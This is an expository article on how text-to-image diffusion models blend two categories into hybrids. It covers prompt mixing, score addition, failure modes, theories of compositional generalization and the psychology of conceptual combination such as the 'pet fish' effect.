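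Switching and alternating tied for first place, and people preferred each of them to averaging in about 60% of comparisons. But the best method varied more from pair to pair than these overall results suggest. Averaging was the clear favourite for turtle and broccoli, with an average rank of 1.44, but came last for rocket and carrot, with 3.44. Splitting showed the opposite pattern, with average ranks of 3.57 for turtle and broccoli and 1.59 for rocket and carrot. Both pairs belong to the "different classes" group, so knowing the kind of pair is not enough to choose a method.

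The study also can't show how often any method works. For each method and pair, the researchers generated ten pictures from different random starts and showed participants only the most appealing one. Participants also had to rank the four pictures even if none was a convincing hybrid. All 2,200 rankings concern the same 22 pictures per method, so the paper's very small p-values are good evidence that people agreed about these pictures, but weaker evidence that the methods would rank in the same order for other pairs.

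### Order, starting noise and distance

The order of the prompts doesn't affect an equal average, but it does affect the other three methods. Depending on which prompt came first, "peacock" and "eagle" gave a peacock with an eagle's beak or an eagle with a peacock's plumage. Switching and splitting usually favoured the first prompt, while alternating usually favoured the second. Anyone reporting that one category dominates another should therefore have tried both orders.

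A number called the seed determines the starting noise, which influences pose, colours and composition whatever the prompt. A lion and a cat generated from the same noise often share a pose, which carries over into their hybrid. Splitting gave subtle but consistent results across ten seeds. Alternating sometimes gave no hybrid and, rarely, a very appealing one. A single striking picture is therefore weak evidence of how well a method works or how the network relates the two categories.

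Similar categories are easier to average, probably because their pictures already have much in common. Averaging the less similar "car" and "lego bricks" produced an almost ordinary car. Alternating works better for visually distant categories, but often by showing both in one scene instead of merging them into a hybrid. For example, the prompts "bull" and "pit" gave a bull in a pit.

### Adding the scores of two categories

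Instead of mixing prompts, a user can run the denoising network once for each prompt and add the results. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Compositional Visual Generation with Composable Diffusion Models*, derive the rule from probabilities. Let x be an image and let a and b be two categories. If membership of a and membership of b are independent once the image is known, then

p(x | a, b) ∝ p(x) · p(a | x) · p(b | x)

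where ∝ means "is proportional to". By Bayes' rule, p(a | x) is proportional to p(x | a)/p(x), and the same holds for b. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the scores, which are the gradients of these logarithms, can simply be added. In terms of the network's noise estimates ε, the rule is

ε̂ = ε(x) + u[ε(x | a) − ε(x)] + v[ε(x | b) − ε(x)]

Here ε(x) is the estimate without a prompt, and each bracket is the change that a category makes to it. The weights u and v set how strongly each category counts. With only one category, this is the formula that most diffusion models use to make pictures follow a prompt more closely. Olearo and colleagues used a weight of 7.5 in that formula. If the steps are small, alternating between two prompts at that weight has roughly the same effect as score addition with u and v both set to 3.75.

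Adding scores works well for placing several objects in one scene. Liu and colleagues trained a model on computer-generated images, each labelled with the position of just one object. When they added the scores for three positions, 31% of the pictures had an object at all three, compared with 7% for the best earlier method. When they specified only one position, 86% of the pictures had an object there.

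The method worked less well for hybrids. Liu and colleagues list a "bird-shape and flower-color object" and a "dog-fur and sofa-shape object" among their failures, and report that such failures usually happen when the objects are in the centre of the image. One possible reason is that the formula favours images that fit both descriptions but doesn't require a single object, so a picture of a bird next to a flower fits both "bird" and "flower".

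Adding separate scores can still help with combinations that were missing from training. In *OOD Generalization as a Bifurcation Problem*, Doan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained generators on pairs of handwritten digits but withheld some pairs. On eight withheld pairs, a diffusion model made 323 errors when given both digits in one prompt, and 171 when the researchers added the scores for the left and right digits.

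Most of that benefit came early. Using separate scores for only the first 15% of the steps raised accuracy by 5.3 percentage points, from 87.2%. Another generator used flow matching, a related technique in which the network learns how fast each part of the image should change. Separate scores helped it most slightly later, between 10% and 25% of the way through, and the gain was at most 1.1 points. These results agree with the idea that early steps settle the layout, but the experiment did not test hybrids, because two digits side by side are two objects in fixed places.

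### What the product of two categories contains

A one-dimensional example shows what adding scores aims for. Suppose a single number describes every image, and all numbers are equally probable until someone names a category. Category A has its centre at 0 and a variance of 1. Category B has its centre at 4 and a variance of 0.25, so its members are much more alike. If both follow bell curves, multiplying them gives another bell curve. Its precision, which is 1 divided by the variance, is the sum of the two precisions:

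precision = 1/1 + 1/0.25 = 5, so variance = 1/5 = 0.2

Its centre is the average of the two centres, weighted by precision:

centre = (1 × 0 + 4 × 4)/5 = 3.2

The product lies much closer to B than to A because B is narrower. If images behave similarly, a category whose members all look alike should dominate one with varied members, even when a user gives them equal weights. Changing the weights can correct this. Raising A's weight to 4 gives it the same precision as B and moves the product's centre to 2, halfway between them.

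A mixture of the two categories, unlike the product, takes half its images from A and half from B, so its curve is the average of the two curves and keeps both peaks. Its height is about 0.20 at 0 and 0.40 at 4, but only 0.03 at 2. If A were boars and B toasters, nearly every image would be a boar or a toaster rather than something in between. A user who wants hybrids therefore needs the product, and a set of pictures that contains both categories is not evidence that the generator has combined them.

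### Why added scores miss their target

*Reduce, Reuse, Recycle* (Du, Durkan and colleagues, 2023) showed that adding a network's scores for two categories would not give the product of those categories, even if the network were perfect. This is because the scores apply to noisy images, and multiplying two noisy categories gives a different result from multiplying the categories and then adding noise.

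In the example, noise with a variance of 1 raises the variances of A and B to 2 and 1.25. Their precisions are then 0.5 and 0.8, so the summed scores point towards

(0.5 × 0 + 0.8 × 4)/1.3 = 2.46

The true product with the same noise is still centred at 3.2. The two targets coincide only at zero noise. Following the summed scores from very heavy noise down to none, in tiny steps, gives results centred at about 2.87 with a variance of 0.14, instead of 3.2 and 0.2. The error may matter more in images, because the early steps determine the layout.

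Du and colleagues correct this by pausing at each noise level. Before reducing the noise further, they repeat a small update several times:

new x = x + (s²/2) × summed score + s × fresh random noise

where s sets the size of the update. These repeated updates bring the images close to the distribution that the summed scores describe at that noise level. In the example, the centre of that distribution is 2.46 when the noise has a variance of 1, and it moves to 3.2 as the noise disappears. The images follow it and end up in the right place. Du and colleagues found that simply using more denoising steps, at the same total cost, did not fix the problem.

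They tested the correction on scenes with five objects in specified positions. With an ordinary diffusion model, the simple update raised the share of correct pictures from 57.4% to 60.2%. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, an update that gives the changing image a kind of momentum, raised it to 62.3%. A redesigned model with momentum updates reached 72.7%. The redesigned model computes how probable an image is, up to a constant factor, so the software can reject bad updates. It also makes mixtures possible, since their scores depend on how probable each image is under each category. In a test on ImageNet, they added a classifier's score to that of an ordinary generator without class labels. The share of pictures with the requested class rose from 19% to 66% with the simple update and to 90% with the momentum update.

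The correction can make generation five times slower, and the redesigned model needs twice the memory and computation. Better sampling also can't make up for a product distribution that contains few hybrids. If the most probable images that fit both "boar" and "toaster" show a boar beside a toaster, better sampling will produce that scene more reliably.

### How hybrids fail

Four failures recur, and each leaves a different sign in the picture.

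| Failure | What it would look like for a boar-toaster | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One category dominates | an ordinary boar, perhaps with a metallic sheen | "car" and "lego bricks", averaged, gave a nearly ordinary car |
| Two objects | a boar standing beside a toaster | "bull" and "pit", alternated, gave a bull in a pit |
| Pasted parts | toaster slots on an unaltered boar, with a visible seam | very uneven alternation can break a picture into fragments |
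| Leaking properties | a bristly kitchen wall behind the hybrid | "a bear in a red forest" gave a red bear |

The red bear that Liu and colleagues report is a binding error like CLIP's. A leak can also reveal a composite category. When Olearo and colleagues combined "a portrait of a man" with "Starry Night by van Gogh", every method except alternating made the man's face resemble van Gogh's self-portraits, although *Starry Night* is a landscape. The network seems to have joined the painter's style to his face, much as the classifier joined dumbbells to arms. Olearo and colleagues suggest that the many self-portraits in the training data caused this.

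Comparing the result with pictures of each category alone, generated from the same starting noise, helps show which failure has occurred. If the attempted hybrid is almost identical to one of those pictures, that category has dominated. CLIP is unreliable for scoring hybrids automatically, because a boar beside a toaster may match the words "boar" and "toaster" as well as a real hybrid does. Even when the picture shows a single object with both categories recognisable in it, whoever evaluates it still has to check whether its parts belong together. A fair success rate counts every picture from a set of seeds fixed in advance, including the dull ones.

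### Asking the generators of 2026 for a hybrid

Newer generators draw far more realistic pictures, but they still often fail to make a hybrid from a plain request. Shi, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *A Creative Agent is Worth a 64-Token Template*, report that standard models often don't fuse the two concepts in a prompt such as "a creative vinyl record-inspired skyscraper". They tested mainly FLUX.1, but also Stable Diffusion 3. Both models are from 2024, so the results may not hold for the latest commercial generators.

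*Self-Creative Text-to-Object Generation using Semantic-Aware Spatial Weighting* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) attributes the conventional results to the denoising process, which moves images towards the most common kinds in the training data. Adding the word "creative" to the prompt often fails to prevent this. The paper's method strengthens the features in the centre of the image to produce unusual versions of a single category, but it does not combine two categories.

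Sometimes the generator cannot draw one of the categories even on its own. *TaxaAdapter* (2026) tested generators on 1,103 species, one from each of as many biological families. The pictures looked realistic, but a classifier recognised the right species in only 1.8% of those from FLUX.1-dev, a version of FLUX.1, and 1.9% of those from Stable Diffusion 3.5. Adding a module that supplies embeddings from a model trained on species names and photographs raised the figure for the older Stable Diffusion 1.5 from 1.2% to 61.4%. Before mixing two uncommon categories, a user should therefore check that the generator can draw each of them alone, because a "hybrid of two bee-eaters" may otherwise be a generic bird.

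Specialised methods are designed to make fusion more reliable. Some randomly swap entries between the text embeddings of the two concepts, but Shi and colleagues find this unstable, and it often needs many attempts to produce a good result. Others use a language model to revise the prompt after checking each picture. This improves the fusion, but two such systems took 89 seconds and cost about $0.12 per picture.

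Shi and colleagues' own method, CAT, does the computationally heavy work once, during training. A language model expands short prompts into detailed designs, and an automatic judge discards pairs whose pictures show two objects side by side, lose the main concept or lack the requested style. A small network then learns to convert the embedding of a short prompt into 64 extra entries, which the generator receives along with the original prompt. Training brings the average and spread of the extended embedding close to those of the detailed design's embedding. It also compares pairs that share a concept, so that going from a mushroom-inspired pavilion to a mushroom-inspired chair changes both embeddings in the same direction.

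CAT takes 24 seconds and costs about $0.025 per picture. Both GPT-4o (a vision-language model) and human participants rated its pictures higher than those of competing methods for originality and for how well they integrated the two concepts. But CAT learned from designs that a language model produced, so its pictures show what FLUX.1 can draw with that help and are weaker evidence of how FLUX.1 combines two categories by itself.

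## Explaining how generative networks produce combinations they were never shown

A diffusion model can sometimes draw a boar-toaster, though its training photographs almost certainly include none. In theory, a model that learned its training objective perfectly could only reproduce its training images, so it could not even draw a new boar. Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, conclude that anything original in a model's pictures must come from falling short of that objective. This does not explain why falling short produces sensible new pictures rather than bad copies. One explanation is that networks join small patches of different training images. Another is that they learn to control properties such as shape and colour separately. More recent work connects the two explanations.

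### Why a perfect score only copies

A training set contains a finite number of images. Adding noise with variance σ² turns each of them into a bell curve centred on that image. Leaving out a rescaling that most models apply, the exact score at a noisy image x is

score = [W₁(y₁ − x) + W₂(y₂ − x) + …]/σ²

where y₁, y₂ and so on are the training images, and each W is the probability that x came from that image before the noise was added. Every training image pulls x towards itself, and closer images have larger weights.

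Suppose the training set consists of two one-pixel images, black (−1) and white (1), and x is 0.1. When the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the white image has a weight of 0.55 and the black one 0.45. When the standard deviation falls to 0.2, the white image's weight is 0.993. Moving x towards white raises that weight, which strengthens the pull towards white. When the noise is gone, x has reached one of the two training images.

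Real networks can copy their training images when they have few of them. Levine and Weiss (2026), in *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity*, trained a network on 1,000 photographs of celebrities, and it mostly copied the photographs. In *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations* (2023), generated images became less similar to their closest training image as the training set grew.

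### Mosaics of small patches

Kamb and Ganguli identify two properties of convolutional networks that prevent them from learning the exact score. One is locality: the score at each pixel depends only on a neighbourhood around it. The other is equivariance: shifting the input shifts the output equally, because the network applies the same weights at every position. Kamb and Ganguli work out the most accurate score possible under each restriction alone and under both together. The resulting formulas turn noise into pictures without any training.

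With locality alone, the formula above keeps its form, but each pixel has its own weights, which depend on how well its neighbourhood matches the same place in each training image. Distant parts of a picture can therefore copy different training images. With equivariance alone, the formula only produces training images shifted to new positions. With both, a pixel's neighbourhood can match a patch from any position in any training image, so a piece from the top left of one photograph can appear at the bottom right of the new picture.

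This allows an enormous number of combinations. If two training images are each cut into 16 patches, and each patch of a new picture comes from the same place in one or the other, there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible mosaics. If each patch can instead come from any place in either image, there are 32 options for each place and about 10²⁴ possible mosaics.

Most of these mosaics are impossible because overlapping neighbourhoods must be consistent with each other. Kamb and Ganguli proved that if the process settles, every pixel in the finished picture has the same value as the centre of the training patch that best matches its neighbourhood. They illustrate this with one black and one white training image and neighbourhoods of 3 by 3 pixels. Every pixel in a new picture must then be black or white and have the majority colour of its neighbourhood.

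The possible patterns can be counted in a smaller version, where 16 pixels form a ring and each neighbourhood consists of a pixel and the two beside it. Every pixel must match at least one of its neighbours. This rules out most of the 65,536 patterns but leaves 2,206, of which only two are training images.

To test the theory, Kamb and Ganguli gave their formulas and trained networks the same starting noise and compared the pictures. The networks had learned from handwritten digits, clothes, small photographs of ten kinds of object, or celebrity faces. The researchers had to calibrate only the size of the neighbourhood at each noise level, which they measured in the trained networks. With the better formula for each network, the median r² was between 0.89 and 0.96, where 1 is a perfect match. This is strong evidence because the theory predicted individual pictures, not just their average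 properties.

The fit was weaker for a network that also used attention, which lets distant parts of an image influence one another. On the small photographs, the median r² was 0.77, compared with 0.48 for the exact score. The network often drew a coherent object where the formula gave a loose mosaic with a similar layout. Most current generators use attention, so the theory leaves out much of what makes their objects coherent.

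The theory also explains the familiar mistake of extra limbs. The neighbourhoods in the trained networks were large at first and shrank to less than about five pixels across late in the process. At that stage, one part of the picture can turn into a sleeve regardless of sleeves forming elsewhere, so nothing limits the total to two. Given the same noise, both the networks and the formula produced trousers with three legs and tops with three arms.

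### Whether the network or the data causes locality

Kamb and Ganguli attribute locality to the design of convolutional networks. *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics* (Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that it comes from the training images. Nearby pixels in photographs usually carry more information about one another than distant ones do, so a network could learn to rely on nearby pixels whatever its design. *Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization* (2024) found that different networks depart from the exact score in similar ways. At all but the highest noise levels, patch-based estimates were closer to the networks' output than the exact solution was.

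Levine and Weiss challenge both explanations. They used the same 1,000 faces to train variants of a U-Net, a common convolutional design that shrinks an image in stages and then enlarges it again.

| Change to the network | Pictures |
|---|---|
| None (three shrinking stages) | new, fairly realistic faces |
| Four shrinking stages | mostly copies of training images |
| Two shrinking stages | badly distorted faces |
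| Fewer channels | blurred faces |
| Opposite edges of the image joined | features in the wrong places |

All the networks had the same training data, so the data alone can't explain the differences. The last two changes didn't alter the neighbourhood's size, so size can't explain everything either.

Networks can produce new pictures without locality. Levine and Weiss also trained networks in which every output could depend on the whole image, but all the information had to pass through a narrow layer. The network copied the training images when that layer had 1,000 units, but produced new faces, with less detail, when it had 500 or 100. These experiments are small, but they suggest that a network can avoid copying in several ways, only some of which give realistic pictures.

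### Controlling shape, colour and size separately

The patch theory also does not easily explain combinations that need a patch found in no training image. Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) studied such a case with simple shapes in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*. They trained a diffusion model on large red circles, large red triangles, small red circles and large blue circles, then requested the combinations they had left out. Each request consisted of three numbers for shape, size and colour, which avoided the binding errors of text encoders.

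Three of the missing combinations differ from the nearest training class in one property, and the small blue triangle differs in two. Rough shapes and sizes appeared by the fourth pass through the training data, but the objects were still mostly red at the tenth. By about the twentieth, the model could draw blue objects in combinations that differ from a training class in only one property. It learned the small blue triangle last, at about the fortieth.

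The combined success rate rose late and suddenly, partly because the researchers multiplied the scores for shape, size and colour, so a picture counts as correct only if all three are right. If each property is right half the time and the errors are independent, all three are right 12.5% of the time. At 90% each, that rises to 73%. Raising the accuracy on every property from 50% to 70% adds 22 percentage points to the combined rate, while raising it from 70% to 90% adds 39. The rest of the delay occurred because the model learned to control colour much later than shape and size.

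Okawa and colleagues describe the pattern with a simple formula. If a model has probability p of acquiring any given ability at each step, and needs n abilities for a combination, the probability that it has all of them after t steps is

(1 − (1 − p)ᵗ)ⁿ

With p = 0.1, the probability that a model has acquired a single ability reaches 90% after 22 steps, a combination of three after 32, and a combination of ten after 44. Larger combinations take longer, but not in proportion to their size. The formula assumes that a model acquires each ability independently and never loses one, and their next experiment shows how badly the first assumption can fail.

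In that experiment, the only small objects in the training set were blue triangles. When the researchers requested small circles, the model drew small triangles. It had associated small size with triangles, much as the classifier in an earlier section associated dumbbells with arms. Further training on large blue triangles didn't correct this, and further training on small circles made the model forget other things it had learned. Whether a model can produce a new combination therefore depends on the number of training images and on which properties vary separately in them.

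The team also tried photographs of faces, using gender, smiling and hair colour as the properties. The model again tended to learn combinations closer to the training classes first. It learned one unseen combination earlier than expected, which the researchers attribute to the larger number of women in the dataset.

### When a prompt fails to bring out an ability

A model may have an ability that ordinary prompts don't reveal. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* (2024), Park, Okawa and colleagues trained diffusion models on large red, large blue and small red circles, then asked for small blue ones. They plotted each model's progress in a "concept space", a graph with colour accuracy on one axis and size accuracy on the other.

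At first, the models drew something close to one of the familiar classes. Their path through concept space then turned sharply towards the correct combination. How fast a model learned a property depended on the property's "concept signal", which is how much the image changes when the property changes. For example, increasing the contrast between the red and the blue made the models learn colour sooner.

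Park and colleagues tested copies of one of these models saved at different points in training. Ordinary requests for small blue circles worked after about 8,000 training steps in some runs and failed in others. The researchers then tried strengthening the "blue" component inside the network or exaggerating the colour in the request, for instance by changing its red, green and blue values from (0.4, 0.4, 0.6) to (0.3, 0.3, 0.7). Both methods worked in all five runs from about 6,000 steps, close to the point where the path turned.

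The gap was larger for photographs. A model trained on celebrity faces without any women in hats had not learned to draw one from an ordinary request after 2 million training steps. The researchers could get such pictures after about 500,000 steps by changing the model's internal representations. So if a generator draws a plain boar when asked for a boar-toaster, it may still be able to combine the two. Exaggerating the weaker category is an easy way to check.

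Incomplete captions can make an ability harder to learn. Many captions say "strawberry" without mentioning red, and Park and colleagues show a generator drawing a red strawberry when prompted with "yellow strawberry". They reproduced the problem by removing the word "red" from some of the labels for red triangles. As they removed it from more labels, the triangles the model drew when asked for blue ones turned purple and then red. With half the labels incomplete, exaggerating the colour still produced blue triangles after about 1,000 steps, while ordinary requests failed in three of five runs even after 2,000.

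### Local scores that also depend on the prompt

The patch theory describes generators that work without a prompt or with just a class name. It doesn't explain how the words in a longer prompt determine which patches appear where. *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion* (Bradley, 2025) extends locality to the prompt. A generator has local conditional scores if the score at each pixel depends only on a limited set of other pixels and the relevant parts of the prompt.

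Suppose a prompt has two parts, c₁ for the left half of the picture and c₂ for the right half. If the halves are independent, the probability of the whole picture is

p(x | c₁, c₂) = p(left half | c₁) × p(right half | c₂)

Bradley calls this structure conditional projective composition. In the general version, each part of the prompt controls its own set of pixels, and a further factor covers any remaining pixels.

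Bradley proves that a distribution has this structure if and only if it has local conditional scores that follow the same division. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. The score at a pixel on the left is the slope of that sum with respect to the pixel. Only the first term contains that pixel, so the score depends only on the left half and c₁. Conversely, if changing pixels on the right never affects the score on the left, the logarithm has no term that mixes the two halves, so it is a sum of separate terms and the probability is a product.

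This explains how a single model could handle a new combination of familiar parts. If it has learned what c₁ does on the left and what c₂ does on the right, it doesn't need an example of both together. Explicit score addition gets a similar result by running the model separately for each part of the prompt, but here the model has to learn to separate the parts itself.

Real scenes fit the theory only approximately, since objects cast shadows and hide one another. Bradley shows that small departures from independence cause only small errors, and that the departures shrink as noise increases. A model could therefore determine the number and position of objects early, when they are closest to independent, and add the details later.

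### Drawing more objects than the training images contain

Bradley tested the theory with CLEVR, a set of computer-generated scenes of simple solid objects. The models learned from scenes with a few objects and then had to draw scenes with more objects at requested positions. One model received the positions as a grid that marked every object, another as a grid that marked only one object chosen at random, and a third as a list of coordinates.

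Bradley then built local versions of the two models that failed. These denoise the image in overlapping patches, and each patch receives only its location in the image and the position marks that fall inside it. The table gives the largest number of objects each model could handle.

| Model | Trained on 1 object | Trained on 1–3 objects | Trained on 1–5 objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, every object marked | 1 | 7 | 10 |
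| Grid, one object marked | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| List of positions | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Grid, one object marked, local version | 5 | 9 | 10 |
| List of positions, local version | not tested | 9 | not tested |

Among the models without enforced locality, only the one with a fully marked grid generalized well beyond its training. Bradley measured this model's locality by removing one position mark at a time and recording where the score changed. At high noise, the score at each object's position changed only when that object's mark was removed. The two models that failed to generalize did not show this pattern. Across a wider range of models, those that responded more locally to the marks also tended to generalize further.

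The local versions are better evidence than this correlation, because they show that enforcing locality can cause the improvement. When Bradley enlarged the patches of the local grid model to cover the whole image, the model failed again, so it is unlikely that some other change in training was responsible.

The scores in the table come from a lenient test, however. A model passed at a given number if at least half its pictures had that many objects and at least 90% were no more than two objects short. When the local grid model trained on one to three objects had to draw nine, only 34% of its pictures contained exactly nine, and another 31% contained ten. The local list model also often misplaced objects.

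### What happens in a large text-to-image model

Bradley then examined SDXL, a large version of Stable Diffusion, with a prompt that asked for a dog on the left, a horse in the middle and a cat on the right. The score at each pixel depended mostly on nearby pixels, especially at low noise. But removing a word had nearly the same effect in different parts of the picture, so the word "dog" did not act mainly on the left. As the theory would predict, SDXL also rarely put all three animals in the right places.

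The words might still act separately inside the network. A style such as watercolour affects every pixel in a picture of a cat, but the network could represent "watercolour" and "cat" along perpendicular directions. Bradley compared SDXL's internal responses to 24 prompts for animals, art styles, foods and accessories. Responses to prompts from the same group had average cosine similarities between 0.41 and 0.47, compared with 0.27 to 0.33 for prompts from different groups.

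This is only weak evidence for separate control. If the network controlled an animal and a style completely separately, their similarity would be zero. Bradley also notes that passing this test is necessary but not sufficient to show separate control. Inside the network, similarities were 1.4 to 1.6 times as high within groups as between them, but the ratio was already 1.42 in the finished pixels. The separation was clearest near the middle of the network and at high noise, which are reasonable places to look for control over a picture's broad content.

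Nobody outside its developer can check which combinations SDXL saw in training, so Bradley also examined a model trained on a known set of 50 million Flickr images. A search of the captions found "a cat eating sushi", in a description of a mural, but nothing like "a cow jumping over a candlestick". The model still drew some plausible pictures of the cow scene. Captions can omit part of what an image shows, so the search can't completely rule out an example, but a caption would probably have included something so strange.

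### Finding the parts from a single picture

These experiments start from properties or words that the researchers chose. In *Test-Time Compositional Generalization in Diffusion Models via Concept Discovery*, Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2026) instead start from one picture of an unseen combination and look for its parts in the model's scores.

Their method adds noise to the picture and then repeatedly moves it in the direction of the score, without reducing the noise level, until it reaches a peak of probability, where the score is zero. Rescaling the result gives a clean image that serves as a prototype. Higher noise levels merge similar images, so their peaks represent broader categories.

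The method then selects the prototypes that together best account for the original picture and represents each as a bell curve. It multiplies the curves, giving each prototype more weight at the pixels it matches best. The product's score has a simple formula and guides the diffusion model towards new pictures of the same combination. As an optional last step, the researchers fine-tune a small add-on to the model on 256 of these pictures.

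They tested this on coloured digits with 40 withheld combinations of digit, colour and background, and on faces with 23 withheld combinations of attributes. They used F1 to compare the generated images with other images of each withheld combination. F1 is higher here when the generated images look like the combination and cover its variety.

| Method | F1, digits | F1, faces |
|---|---|---|
| Most similar training class | 6.5% | 1.5% |
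| Small variations on the original picture | 0.0% | 20.2% |
| Discovered prototypes | 63.0% | 15.6% |
| Discovered prototypes, with fine-tuning | 76.3% | 24.7% |

The digit experiments show that a model's scores can contain parts that are useful for a combination it never saw. The results for faces are less clear. Without fine-tuning, the prototypes gave more accurate pictures than small variations did, but they covered less of the variety, so their F1 was lower. The method also must start from a picture of the new combination. It can therefore show which familiar images a model relates to a boar-toaster, but not how the model produces the first picture of one from the words.

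### A boar beside a toaster, and a boar-toaster

Bradley's pixel-based account best fits the case of a boar standing beside a toaster. Each word should control one region, so a model that has learned both objects doesn't need a photograph of them together. The CLEVR experiments support this for simple objects, but SDXL's trouble with the three animals shows that a large model may not learn to match each word to its own region.

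In a boar-toaster, both words affect the same pixels, so dividing the picture into regions can't separate their effects. Separate control of properties can explain a hybrid with the shape of a boar and the surface of a toaster, if the network represents shape and surface separately. It explains less when both categories affect the outline. Patches can supply the bristles and the chrome, but small patches can't combine them into a single body. None of these experiments tested such a fused object.

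A variant of the triangle experiment could distinguish between the explanations. Researchers could train two models on equal numbers of red and blue shapes, including red triangles but no blue triangles. One model's training set would include blue shapes with sharp corners, such as stars, while the other's blue shapes would all be round. If the models assemble patches, only the first should draw good blue triangles, because only its training images contain blue corners. If they control shape and colour separately, both should succeed. Okawa and colleagues' model produced small blue triangles although all its training triangles were red, which favours separate control. But the shapes were so simple that the model might have built most of the outline from pieces of blue circles.

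Repeating the experiment with enforced locality would test the difference between scenes and hybrids. Locality should make two separate objects easier to generate, as it did in CLEVR, and a single object whose outline extends over many patches harder. *Breakdown of Local Denoising as Semantic Speciation* (2026) defines the locality gap, which could help to measure this difference, as the change in the best estimate of one region when a distant region is revealed. At the noise levels that determine the outline, revealing the toaster should change the estimate of the boar very little if they stand side by side, and much more if they are parts of the same object.

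## Judging whether a hybrid counts as one kind of thing

Even when an image generator merges a boar and a toaster into a single body, people may not accept the result as one kind of thing, with a name that could apply to other examples. To judge this, an investigator needs to know how people themselves combine two categories. Psychologists have mostly studied this with phrases such as "pet fish". They have found that a combination often has properties that nobody could work out from its parts.

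### Why a guppy is a good pet fish

Fuzzy set theory, a branch of mathematics in which things can belong to a set to some degree, has a simple rule for combining categories. If a guppy is a pet to degree 0.7 and a fish to degree 0.8, it is a pet fish to the smaller degree, 0.7. Smith and Osherson reject this rule in *Conceptual Combination and Fuzzy Set Theory* because a guppy seems to be a better example of a pet fish than of either a pet or a fish.

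They tested the rule with pictures of 48 objects. One group of 20 people rated how well each picture illustrated an adjective, a second group did the same for a noun, and a third for the adjective and noun together. The table gives the average ratings on a 10-point scale for pictures that fit the adjective.

| Adjective's relation to the noun | Example | Adjective | Noun | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
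| Neutral | unsliced apple | 8.71 | 7.25 | 8.65 |
| Counts in favour | red apple | 8.50 | 7.81 | 8.87 |
| Counts against | brown apple | 6.93 | 3.54 | 8.52 |

The brown apple in the last row is a poor example of an apple (3.54) and a middling example of brown (6.93), but an excellent example of a brown apple. All three rules predict too low a rating for the combination, whether they use the smaller rating, the average of the two (about 5.2) or the larger rating.

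According to *The Guppy Effect as Interference* (2012), other combinations show the effect more strongly than guppies do as pet fish. Storms, De Boeck and colleagues argue that a formula based on the two separate ratings can account for the effect after all, and that its predictions improve when it includes contrasting categories, such as birds that are not pets. On this view, a guppy is a good example of a pet fish partly because it is a poor example of a fish that is not a pet.

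### Attributes that a combination inherits, loses or gains

Hampton (1996), in *Emergent Attributes in Combined Concepts*, reviews experiments on the attributes that people give to combinations of categories. Typically, some participants list attributes of two categories and of their combination, and others rate how well each attribute applies to each of the three. Most attributes carry over to the combination. People nearly always keep those they consider necessary, such as a bird's feathers in the case of a pet bird, but may drop those that are only generally true, such as migrating in winter. An attribute can also be emergent, meaning that people apply it to the combination but to neither category alone. For example, they say that pet birds live in cages and talk.

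Emergent attributes are rare when people know examples of the combination. Hampton (1987) counted an attribute as emergent only if people rated it unimportant for both categories but important for the combination in either order ("pets which are also birds" and "birds which are also pets"). Only 3 of 174 attributes qualified. Most of the attributes that passed this test or a more lenient one came from familiar examples. For instance, people can describe a pet bird from what they know about parrots, without having to work out what one would be like.

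Nobody knows of a piece of furniture that is also a fruit. Hampton asked 20 people to imagine nine such objects and describe or draw them, and analysed the answers of the 19 who finished. By his rough count, 170 of the 390 attributes they gave were emergent. He classified the attributes himself, and the task encouraged invention, so this share is not directly comparable with 3 in 174, but the answers do show what people add when they have no examples.

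Much of what participants added resolved a conflict between the two categories. Fruit rots and furniture lasts, so some imagined a fruit that decayed very slowly, others a chair that its owner would regularly replace, and others a fruit still growing on its vine in the living room. They also gave parts of one object the functions of the other, such as a bird's sharp beak that opened cans or a bicycle's pedals that powered a cooker. Other participants relied only on a surface resemblance or a pun, such as offering a skate as a fish that is also a vehicle.

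A boar-toaster made this way might have bread slots along its back and toast the bread with its body heat. A generator can draw the slots without an account of how the animal works. So even if the hide and chrome join smoothly, the picture may seem arbitrary to someone who asks what the parts are for.

People also relax the conditions for belonging to a combined category. They may say that chess is not a sport and later agree that it is a "sport which is a game". Hampton suggests that they compare chess with a single prototype for the combination instead of checking the two categories separately. Someone could similarly accept a picture as a boar-toaster but deny that it shows a boar. An investigator who requires people to classify a hybrid under both original categories may therefore reject hybrids that those people would accept under a combined name.

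### Three readings of two nouns

A request for a hybrid can also be ambiguous. The psychologist Edward Wisniewski distinguishes three ways people interpret an unfamiliar pair of nouns. They may supply a relation, so that a "boar toaster" is a toaster for boar meat. They may transfer a property, so that it is an ordinary toaster with bristles or tusks. Or they may imagine a hybrid that is both a boar and a toaster. In the first two readings, the second noun names the thing and the first modifies it, so a "toaster boar" would be a kind of boar.

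When people interpret a two-noun phrase, they more often transfer a property from one thing to the other if the two are similar. If a generator is given the prompt "boar toaster", a toaster with a boar's bristles is a reasonable answer but a failed hybrid. A fair test of hybrids should therefore ask for one object that is both a boar and a toaster.

### What an average of two embeddings can reproduce

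Averaging two embeddings reproduces some of this behaviour. Suppose an embedding had one number for each of four attributes. The values below are invented, and the last column gives the embedding of a guppy.

| Attribute | Pet | Fish | Average | Guppy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept at home | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Has fur | 0.8 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Has gills | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Lives in a bowl | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

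The guppy's cosine similarity is 0.45 to "pet", 0.58 to "fish" and 0.71 to the average of the two. The average reproduces the pet-fish effect because the guppy shares something with each category and the average combines both.

But a furry fish that has gills and lives in someone's home, though not in a bowl, has the embedding (1, 1, 1, 0) and a similarity of 0.99 to the average. By this measure it is a much better pet fish than a guppy. Averaging halves the values for fur and gills, whereas a person would remove the fur, because fish can't have it, and keep the gills in full. The average has no bowl because neither category has one, and any weighted average of two zeros is zero. An equal average also can't distinguish a boar toaster from a toaster boar.

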